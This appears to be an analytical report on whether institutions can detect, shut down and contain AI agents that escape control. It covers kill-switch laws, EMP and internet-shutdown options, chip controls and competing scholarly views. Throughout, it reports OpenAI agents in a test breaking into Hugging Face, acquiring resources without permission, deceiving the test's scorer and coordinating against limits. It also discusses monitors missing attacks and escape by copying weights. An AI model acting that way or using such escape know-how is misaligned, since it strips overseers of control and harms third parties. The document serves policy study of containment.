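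- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- deception
- avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven have already appeared, so the warning level depends on where and how often they occur:

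| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
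| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published this scale five months before the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to place on it. The attack happened during a test, which suggests level 1. But the agents acquired resources without permission, tried to deceive the test's scorer, coordinated in ways OpenAI had meant to prevent, and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. The scale probably gives too much weight to whether a model is in use or still in testing.

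Outsiders may be able to detect some signs of an escaped AI system without its developer's help. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) and identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. These include conversations that users post online, unexpected connections to other computers, and mismatches between what a system tells its operators and what it does. The specialists were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on one of these models has to contact it for every step of its reasoning.

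Detection works worst for an escaped copy running on its own hardware, because it doesn't need a cloud company and leaves far fewer outside traces. Bollinger and colleagues rate detecting a self-copying system as having low feasibility unless regulators can demand private data. They also accept that public sources can't reveal loss of control in real time. For example, Transluce's search of public records found one attack that was already 100 days old.

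Developers' own monitors can be much faster, but they miss things too. Axios reports that Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system missed half of the attacks in all ten tries, and it caught only eight of them every time.

### Who could give the order?

The United States had no law designed for shutting down a dangerous model when two members of Congress proposed one in July 2026. Their House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain companies to keep a way of shutting down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

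TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that an order under the bill could follow a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Without such a law, officials have to adapt powers meant for other purposes. Roll Call reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Export controls can keep a model from foreign customers, but they don't stop it from running inside the company that developed it. A 1934 law lets the president close communication networks during a war or the threat of one, but it seems a poor fit for an attack that no country ordered. Texas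 may have a more practical precedent in its requirement, in force since 2025, that new large data centres have equipment that lets utilities cut their power when the grid is short of electricity.

The European Commission can order a supplier to take a model off the market, but that wouldn't remove a copy that nobody was selling. Britain's AISI has no such power, but ministers can issue temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if serious harm threatens and existing laws aren't enough. They could probably use these to close a data centre. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and no government used the power in the Act's first 20 years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

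A shutdown order to a developer may work well while the developer still runs the model, but the developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's server. A government would have to find the server and order its owner to disconnect it. If the server was abroad, the government would have to ask the other country's government to do this, or act without its permission.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do quickly and alone if copies of a rogue AI were spreading worldwide and threatening catastrophe. Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, considered an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI programs.

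Governments could try to disable the AI's hardware by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, which produces a pulse that can destroy electronics. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The explosions could also cripple the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike.

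Shutting down the internet would be hard because engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. The United States might manage to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Getting the largest network operators to stop directing traffic might be more effective, but most of them are probably outside the United States.

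Governments could also cut the internet's physical connections. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would remain. The shutdown would also harm banks, emergency services and traffic control. Even if it stopped copies of the AI system from spreading and coordinating, people would still have to remove them and organise that work without the internet.

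Governments could also use AI against the rogue system. One kind of program would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power. Another would find and delete copies of the system, with the advantage of having entire data centres to run on. But a program capable enough to succeed might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

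Vermeer concludes that the three existing tools may not offer an effective solution, so preventing the crisis and planning with other countries are essential. An emergency plan that relied on any of these tools would be close to what Clarke calls a fantasy document. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better when officials know where the copies are.

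### Can governments reach the chips?

The best reason to think governments could cope is that AI systems physically depend on chips, electricity and network connections, which people have to maintain. Police can enter a data centre, and a utility can cut its power. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical limits it can't get round. He suggests, for example, giving power systems rapid shutdown controls that people operate physically. Axios describes a 2024 proposal for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence.

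This argument is strongest for training new models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Governments could find these sites and station inspectors there.

Closing large data centres would work much less well against a model that already exists than against the training of a new one, because running a model takes only a few chips. The weights of the largest open models (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could close every large data centre in the country and still miss a copy in a university basement. That copy would be less dangerous, since the hardware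 there couldn't run thousands of agents at once. Closing the large data centres might therefore make the situation less urgent, but the government could still face a long search for the remaining copies.

Physical control would also be much harder if the copies were in a country that refused to help. Officials might not dare to cut the power if hospitals and food supplies depended on the same data centres. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare these services for a shutdown, which would make officials more willing to order one. The argument would fail more completely if robots under the AI system's control could run power plants and replace broken chips. The most dangerous systems Vermeer considers could survive without human maintainers, but nothing OpenAI's agents did in 2026 suggests that those agents could.

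### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to restrain it. Under his plan, which builds on an earlier proposal for an international agreement, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. To enforce the ban, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computing. Countries would also verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

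Barnett identifies 15 ways in which this plan could become much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| What goes wrong | Examples | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Smuggled chips, chip factories in more places | 0 of 3 |
| Limits on training stop working | More efficient training methods, training across many small sites | 2 of 4 |
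| Somebody develops or releases a dangerous model | A model that can automate AI research | 3 of 3 |
| Restraint becomes politically difficult | Dependence on AI, countries that refuse inspections | 0 of 5 |

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because software is easy to copy. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had.

More efficient training could make the plan useless even if nobody breaks a rule. Each year, developers need less computing to reach the same level of ability, with estimates of the reduction ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Training an equally capable model would take about 400 chips five years from now at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 chips two years from now at the faster rate. Inspectors might hope to find most clusters of 400 chips, but they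 have little chance of finding every cluster of 30.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and MIRI has long argued for halting the development of advanced AI. A government that expects more benefit from AI might be less willing to accept the plan's drawbacks. The plan also requires rival countries to let inspectors into sensitive military sites. Barnett classes a refusal as reversible, but developers could make irreversible changes while it lasted.

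Parts of the plan would be useful even to a government that did not want to halt AI. Participants in RAND's exercise asked which systems they should unplug. A register of large chip clusters, with the name of someone who can cut the power at each one, would give them part of the answer.

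## Can a less capable institution hold a more capable agent?

Institutions already restrain people who are cleverer than any of their officials. The accountants who help rich people avoid tax are often better paid than the inspectors who check their work, yet tax offices collect most of what people owe. Few prison guards could outwit every prisoner, but escapes are rare.

Numbers help an institution hold someone more capable than its members, because fifty investigators can work on one fraud and only one of them has to find the fraudster's mistake. Officials also have the legal authority to give an order without first winning an argument, and they can back it up with force. Because power is divided, a brilliant liar has to fool several people with different jobs, such as a guard, a judge and an auditor.

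An institution doesn't have to match an agent's ability if it starts with a large enough advantage. A chess engine would beat any grandmaster from the normal starting position, but it would usually lose a slow game if it started without its queen. In very fast games, though, engines have beaten strong players even without a queen.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the fullest cases that people can stay in control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects people and institutions can shape, as they did with earlier technologies. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

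They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they want to stop capability from turning into power. They rely on three main premises:

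1. People can use AI too. The right comparison is therefore between an AI system and people working with AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the system to be far ahead on few real-world tasks. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.
2. Control doesn't require a person to approve every action. Circuit breakers can halt a system that passes a set limit, access rules can restrict it to the files it needs, and designers can make its actions reversible. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also watch more capable ones.
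3. Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are costly. If a robot sent to buy paperclips quickly stole them instead, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to become more resilient, or better able to deal with harm. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. If one of these defences fails, the others still work. The main alternative, nonproliferation, keeps powerful AI in a few hands and can fail all at once if somebody leaks a model.

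They leave military AI out of their analysis and acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case about the economy, but not about safety. They replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The risk of misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan still expects AI's wider effects to take decades, as he says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He may be right about offices and hospitals, but adopting AI slowly doesn't protect them from attackers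 who use it.

The Hugging Face attack led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise more of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

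These corrections weaken the third premise in particular. Nobody at Hugging Face had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with anything. The agents used their capabilities to gain power by breaking in, before the slow process of earning trust had begun.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough. They say known methods would have prevented the attack, though they don't consider controlling AI agents a solved problem. They also take some comfort that agents gave an early warning by misbehaving in public while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. That is a good reason for hope, but the sample of known incidents is biased, because agents that were good at hiding their traces would be less likely to appear in it.

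Critics of the original essay also question its use of history. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects and still differ fundamentally from earlier technologies. On the other side, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the measures needed to address them are less novel than either side thinks. Its two writers have spent years criticising environmental alarm and claim no expertise in AI. Their rule of thumb is reasonable for new technologies in general, but it can't show whether AI is an exception.

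### Hanson's case for law and competition

The economist Robin Hanson puts more weight on ordinary incentives. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he predicts something like "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AI systems. Customers prefer systems that behave well, courts punish firms whose systems don't, and every leading system has rivals that are about as good. Firms would still sometimes cheat customers or pollute, but he thinks such cases are rare.

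This requires change to be fairly gradual, so that no single project gets far ahead of the rest. Hanson argues that a project could get that far ahead only through a technical advance that was sudden, useful for almost everything and kept secret for a long time. Each of these features is rare, and the combination is rarer still. He also thinks that owners who test and monitor a profitable AI system would notice if its aims changed radically.

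Robin Hanson has defended a version of this view since at least 2009, when he wrote "Prefer Law to Values", which Hanania lists in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanson compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. He argues that retirees need neighbours who respect their property, even if those neighbours don't share their values. Robots would have a reason to respect human property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

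Comparing humans among robots to retirees may be too optimistic, because powerful groups have often upheld the law among themselves while denying its protection to others. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later the army forced the Cherokee to leave anyway, and thousands died, yet white Americans' property rights didn't collapse. Retirees are also safer than humans might be among robots, because retirees can vote and younger people expect to retire themselves.

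Hanson's argument also fails if AI systems side with one another against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems could reach agreements that humans couldn't join, because humans couldn't verify what the systems would do. According to a comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Hanson considers it quite implausible that they would all merge to defeat the checks of competition.

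In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated against Hugging Face, which shows that running many agents isn't enough to create competition between them. But these agents all came from the same company and had similar tasks, so the events don't settle the question.

Law may also become easier to evade. *Can We Rely on Law* cites an experiment in which a small AI model did surprisingly well at finding loopholes, and predicts that the cost of finding them will fall rapidly. A firm that now pays lawyers to search one tax code could have AI search every regulation it faces. Legislators could use the same tools to find the loopholes first, but they would still have to pass an amendment to close each one.

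### Why clever people are easier to restrain

The FBI eventually caught Ted Kaczynski, the gifted mathematician known as the Unabomber, but it took almost 18 years, and his homemade bombs killed three people in that time. It succeeded only after his brother recognised his writing style in an essay he had pressured newspapers into publishing.

The FBI could afford to take so long because Kaczynski worked alone and made only 16 bombs in all that time. He also had a brother and a fixed address, and prison could stop him for good. Societies restrain clever people partly because such people have these limits, but AI agents have only some of them:

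| Clever people are usually | AI agents in 2026 | If the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Few | About 1,200 on one OpenAI test | More copies, as far as the supply of chips allows |
| Slow | Almost three actions a minute for days at Hugging Face | Probably faster |
| Identifiable | Sometimes, if the developer keeps records and comes forward | Harder, if agents get better at hiding their traces |
| Punishable | No, though their developers are | Punishing a developer helps only if it can control its agents |
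| Faced by equals | Yes, by skilled people and similar AI models | Only if defenders' tools improve as fast |

AI agents already have the advantage in speed and numbers. The journalist Mathew Ingram notes that the Hugging Face attack was so large that outside investigators needed AI agents to analyse it. Identification required both luck and OpenAI's cooperation.

Punishment works least well, because deterrence requires an agent that can lose something it cares about, and an AI agent has no property for a court to take and no career to ruin. Some legal scholars propose giving AI systems a few private rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that they would have a stake in the legal system. For now, courts can only hold the developer responsible. That may be enough when the developer was careless and knew how to do better, but it won't be if nobody knows how to keep the agent under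 control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is hopeful about the last condition. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes him as arguing that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. This works if both lawyers faithfully serve their clients. Two lawyers who were copies of the same model might share a fault, or prefer a settlement that suited neither client. Courts also have rules and a judge, so equal capability may protect a defender less elsewhere. For example, a network's defender has to cover every weak point because an attacker needs only one.

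Present agents are easier to stop than people as long as their weights stay on machines their developer controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) stresses that the agents in the Hugging Face attack never copied their weights out of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could therefore stop them by switching off the machines they ran on. This advantage would disappear if agents learned to copy their weights and run them elsewhere.

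### How much do repeated attempts matter?

A bank card's four-digit PIN is a simple example of a defence that depends on limiting attempts. A thief's guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, which is good enough because the bank typically blocks the card after three wrong guesses.

Suppose an AI agent has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking through some defence, but nobody limits its attempts. If it makes 17,600 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

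1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^17,600 ≈ 0.83, or 83%

The figure of 17,600 is roughly the number of actions that investigators recovered from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But the calculation doesn't describe that attack, because many of the actions weren't separate attempts to break in. Agents also have to read files and check results.

Real attempts aren't independent either, and some kinds of dependence help the attacker. A thief who never repeats a wrong four-digit PIN will find the right one within 10,000 guesses, and OpenAI's agents could similarly tell one another what they had tried.

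Other kinds help the defender, because a method that fails once will often fail every time. Suppose 5% of defences have a certain flaw, and an agent attacking one of these finds the flaw in one attempt out of 500. Its average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000 (0.05 × 1/500). But 17,600 attempts on a single target have only about a 5% chance of succeeding even once, since they all fail if the flaw isn't there.

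An agent that doesn't care which organisation it breaks into can move on to another when an attempt fails. If 20 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of having a flaw it can exploit, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger problem for a society than for any one institution. If the organisations all use the same software, the risk is higher or lower depending on whether that software has the flaw.

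A defender can also end the attack early. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of getting the agents caught and shut out. If they keep trying until one of these happens, the chance that they succeed first is

s ÷ (s + d)

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding (*s*) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being detected (*d*), the agents have about a 9% chance of succeeding before they are caught, even if they could otherwise keep trying forever. So a defender can miss almost every attempt and still usually stop the agents before they succeed.

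That requires the defender to stop the agents as soon as it catches them. Suppose instead that it notices the first attempt but takes two days to shut the agents out. At the rate of the Hugging Face attack, they would make about 7,800 more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, they would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defender took 30 minutes, they would make about 80 more attempts and have less than a 1% chance. The defender may therefore gain more from responding faster than from responding more cleverly.

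### What if the overseer can't understand the agent?

Limits on attempts work even if the defender doesn't understand what the agent is doing, but many other checks depend on that understanding. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can then follow the reasons for a decision, judge its results and object to it.

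Legislators oversee central banks, although the banks' staff know much more about monetary policy than most legislators do. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and replace the leadership. If one check is weak, the others can make up for it.

Rost thinks these checks would fail together if an AI system far exceeded its overseers. Each check relies on someone being able to judge the system's work independently. Legislators would struggle to question a system whose answers they couldn't follow, or to know when to replace it. The system might also influence the statistics they use to assess it.

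Multiple checks can provide much less protection when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each catch 70% of bad decisions. If they work independently, fewer than 3% of bad decisions get past all three (0.3³). But if all three catch a bad decision exactly when the overseers understand it, and the overseers understand 70% of them, then 30% get through, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't reduce that.

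The agent might not even need to break any rules. Rost describes three ways in which a very capable system could gain authority that nobody originally meant to give it:

- Legislators see how well it does one job and vote to give it others.
- It exceeds its powers in a crisis, and people approve afterwards because it helped.
- Its job overlaps with neighbouring ones, so it can always find a reason to extend its role.

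Rost's argument is about an AI system with an official role in government, not one that has escaped. He assumes the system is at least trying to do its job, so his conclusions don't depend on it being hostile. They apply only partly to containment, because officials can stop a system without understanding it, although they still need to know when to stop it.

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, since he applies standards from democratic theory to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them.

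That is a fair reply about the standards, but another part of the argument is nearly true by definition. He calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so the usual checks fail whenever the gap is radical. He doesn't say how capable an agent has to be before this happens, which is the useful question. The answer probably varies by task. An AI system might design a power station that no engineer fully understood, but anyone could see whether the lights stayed on.

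### What if the defender is weak?

An AI system may not need to be far more capable than its overseers to be dangerous. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), criticises most AI takeover stories for pitting a brilliant machine against a reasonably competent civilisation. It considers systems only slightly better than people in the relevant fields, which a competent civilisation would catch but ours might not.

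In one scenario, advanced AI systems slowly develop a dangerous virus with the help of human sympathisers, and even describe some of the work in public. Some people notice but have no power to stop it, and those who do are busy or don't believe them. In other scenarios, a minister orders a company to turn off its safety filters, or a company skips a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

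The evidence is mostly blunders at technology companies. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed a model's reward signal, so the model learned to produce the most sexually explicit text it could. The staff were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, an AI agent began deleting the emails of a director of AI alignment, who had to run to her computer to stop it.

Both examples show that experts make silly mistakes, but people stopped or discovered each one fairly quickly. The virus scenario requires many institutions to ignore a visible danger for a long time. The SEC's handling of Madoff is better evidence that this can happen, because his fraud continued for 16 years after the first substantive complaint. But a fraud that seems to make everyone money is unusually easy to ignore, and institutions may respond faster once people start to die.

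Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Incompetence affects AI development too. One reader imagines an internet so full of scams, viruses and bad code that large AI projects become impractical. A disaster could disrupt the production of chips and still leave some survivors.
- A near miss that did severe damage might make organisations much more careful. The essay's author also hopes for this.
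- Well-known scenarios already assume a fair amount of incompetence. Another reader replied that they don't assume enough.

The first objection is partly right, since a society that can't keep its networks running will struggle to build better AI. But it wouldn't apply to a system that already existed and needed only modest equipment to do serious harm.

Another reader suspected that this was one of the main disagreements about how hard it will be to make AI safe. When optimists point to a method that could work, pessimists may agree that it could but doubt that anyone will use it properly. Kapoor and Narayanan's revision fits this description, because they still say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they had wrongly assumed that OpenAI would use them.

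### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about how large the capability gap is and how competent the defender is. In the formula above, greater agent capability raises *s*, the agent's chance of success on each attempt, and greater defender competence raises *d*, the chance of catching the agent and shutting it out.

A more capable agent can be both more likely to succeed on each attempt and harder to catch. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on each attempt and a 1 in 100 chance of being caught. If it keeps trying, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding before the defender stops it. If a better agent is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt and ten times as hard to catch, its chance rises to 50%. This happens even though the defender is as good as before, so its success against current agents may be weak evidence that it can contain the next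 ones.

Hanson expects the gap to stay small because every leading system will have rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people with good tools and enough layers of defence to keep up. Rost considers a gap so large that overseers can't judge what they see, while the argument in the low-competence essay requires only a modest gap because it predicts that the defender will do very badly. These positions are surprisingly compatible, since all four could be right about the cases they address.

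The evidence on *s* is much better than the evidence on *d*. AISI's cyber ranges show how often agents can break into a network when nobody is trying to catch them. Somebody would have to run the same test against a staffed security centre to learn how often it would catch the agents and how quickly it would shut them out.

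## Can institutions improve fast enough, with or without AI's help?

The institutions that struggled with AI agents in 2026 can improve by hiring people, asking for new powers and buying better tools. But agents will improve in the meantime, so a reform that looked good enough when officials designed it may fall short by the time it takes effect.

If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every *d* months, then over a reform that takes *t* months it grows by a factor of

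2^(t/d)

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can do doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months. If we round that to four months, task length would double 4.5 times during an 18-month reform, growing by a factor of about 23. An agent that could do 12-hour tasks when the reform began could do 270-hour tasks when it ended, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If each doubling took seven months instead, the factor would be about 6.

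Being able to do tasks that are 23 times as long doesn't make an agent 23 times as dangerous. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal used a fairly simple method, and the ability to work for seven weeks probably wouldn't have helped it much. The danger also depends on what an agent is trying to do, what it can reach and who is watching. And the trend toward longer tasks may slow.

Some reforms go out of date much faster than others. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". A list of known attack methods could be obsolete before an agency finishes writing it, but a duty to report breaches within three days would still make sense against a much more capable AI agent, as long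 as somebody notices the breach.

Institutions can act within days when they already have the power they need, as the FAA did after a panel blew out of an airliner over Oregon. Getting a new power or building a new capacity usually takes much longer.

### How quickly have institutions reformed after a shock?

In September and October 2022, hackers stole data on millions of Australians from Optus, a telephone company, and Medibank, a health insurer. The government published a new cyber security strategy in November 2023, and parliament passed a Cyber Security Act a year later. The act requires businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), this fairly modest requirement took effect on 30 May 2025, 18 months after the strategy and more than two and a half years after the thefts.

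The United States moved much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress created the TSA in 69 days and gave it a year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The agency hired more than 40,000 people and met the deadline.

| Reform | Time taken | Growth in task length if it doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2001 attacks to the law creating the TSA | 69 days | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
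| From the attacks to federal screeners in every commercial airport | 14 months | About 12 times | About 4 times |
| From Australia's cyber strategy to the duty to report ransoms | 18 months | About 23 times | About 6 times |
| From the Medibank theft to the same duty | 31 months | Over 200 times | About 22 times |

The TSA's case shows that a government can build a large institution in little more than a year. It doesn't show that the institution will be adequate, since undercover testers later found serious weaknesses in its screening. (The private screeners it replaced had done badly in tests too.)

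Congress moved so fast because nearly 3,000 people had died and the country had watched it happen, whereas the AI breaches of 2026 killed nobody. If institutions reform quickly only after a disaster, they will reform too late to prevent the first one.

One way around this is to agree on the response before an emergency, since reaching agreement is the slow part. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for evidence. It suggests "if-then" triggers that automatically start stricter controls when a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears. Xavier hasn't tested the idea, and the triggers would have to be clearer than the warning scale for loss of control, which is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack.

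### Australia after the Medicare breach

The Australian government had already shown it could set up an office quickly. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI inside his department, with immediate effect, according to the science news service Scimex.

On 24 September, the day Albanese told the public about the Medicare breach, his department, PM&C, published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of whether Australia's laws and procedures were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident. The government published the review's 18 recommendations 47 days later, on 10 November, and accepted them all. It also promised a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports.

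Little of this had changed the law by December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that under the recommendation on incident reports, the government need only consider a duty to report, with no start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. The only firm deadline is for the agencies responsible for national crisis plans, which must report by the end of 2026 on how AI affects them. Until the law changes, developers decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

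Two of the recommendations could work against each other. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes one that would protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and another that would explore a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report incidents, which is why American pilots report their mistakes to NASA and not to the FAA. Australia could have both rules if prosecutors couldn't use what a company had disclosed, but much would depend on how the rules were written.

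Other recommendations, such as training staff and making fewer government systems accessible from the internet, don't need a new law. They may do more than a criminal offence would to prevent another breach like the Medicare one. Agencies can also move quickly on their own. In October, several took their websites offline and urgently patched them after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

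It is harder to tell whether Australia will have the staff to do all this. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan included people to test models and investigate incidents. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review shows that Australia's protections are "really good". The government hasn't published the full review, partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't check his claim.

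In 2024 ANAO, the national audit office, examined how Services Australia, which ran the Medicare portal, managed cyber incidents. CyberMaterial reports that the auditors found its arrangements only "partly effective". The agency agreed to make ten improvements. That agreement clearly wasn't enough to ensure that it read OpenAI's warning promptly two years later, though it may have made many of the improvements by then.

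### Britain's reviews

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced that it would use advanced AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, consider stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's defences, TechRadar reports.

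Hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, on 26 November. The department took its online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham's office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. Burnham didn't say whether people or an AI agent had carried out the attack.

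Within four days of the DWP cyber attack, the government ordered an investigation, an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of defences across government. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has moved much more slowly. The government announced it in July 2024, and parliament still hadn't passed it when the attack happened.

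In both countries, ministers ordered reviews within days, but changes to the law take years. The reviews may be useful, but they don't themselves keep any AI system contained. Britain already knew about many of its weaknesses from two years of GovAssure.

### Can overseers use AI too?

A common reply to worries about slow reform is that overseers can use AI too. With fast AI tools, a slow agency might keep up without a new law. Hugging Face provides some evidence for this, having used AI both to detect intruders and to work out what they had done.

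British officials have tried it on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons where staff used leading AI models to search public computer code from nine departments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the hackathons produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some of the flaws were previously unknown, and some could have let an intruder skip the login or run programs on a government machine. The models could also follow a weakness from one service into another, while ordinary scanning software examines one service at a time.

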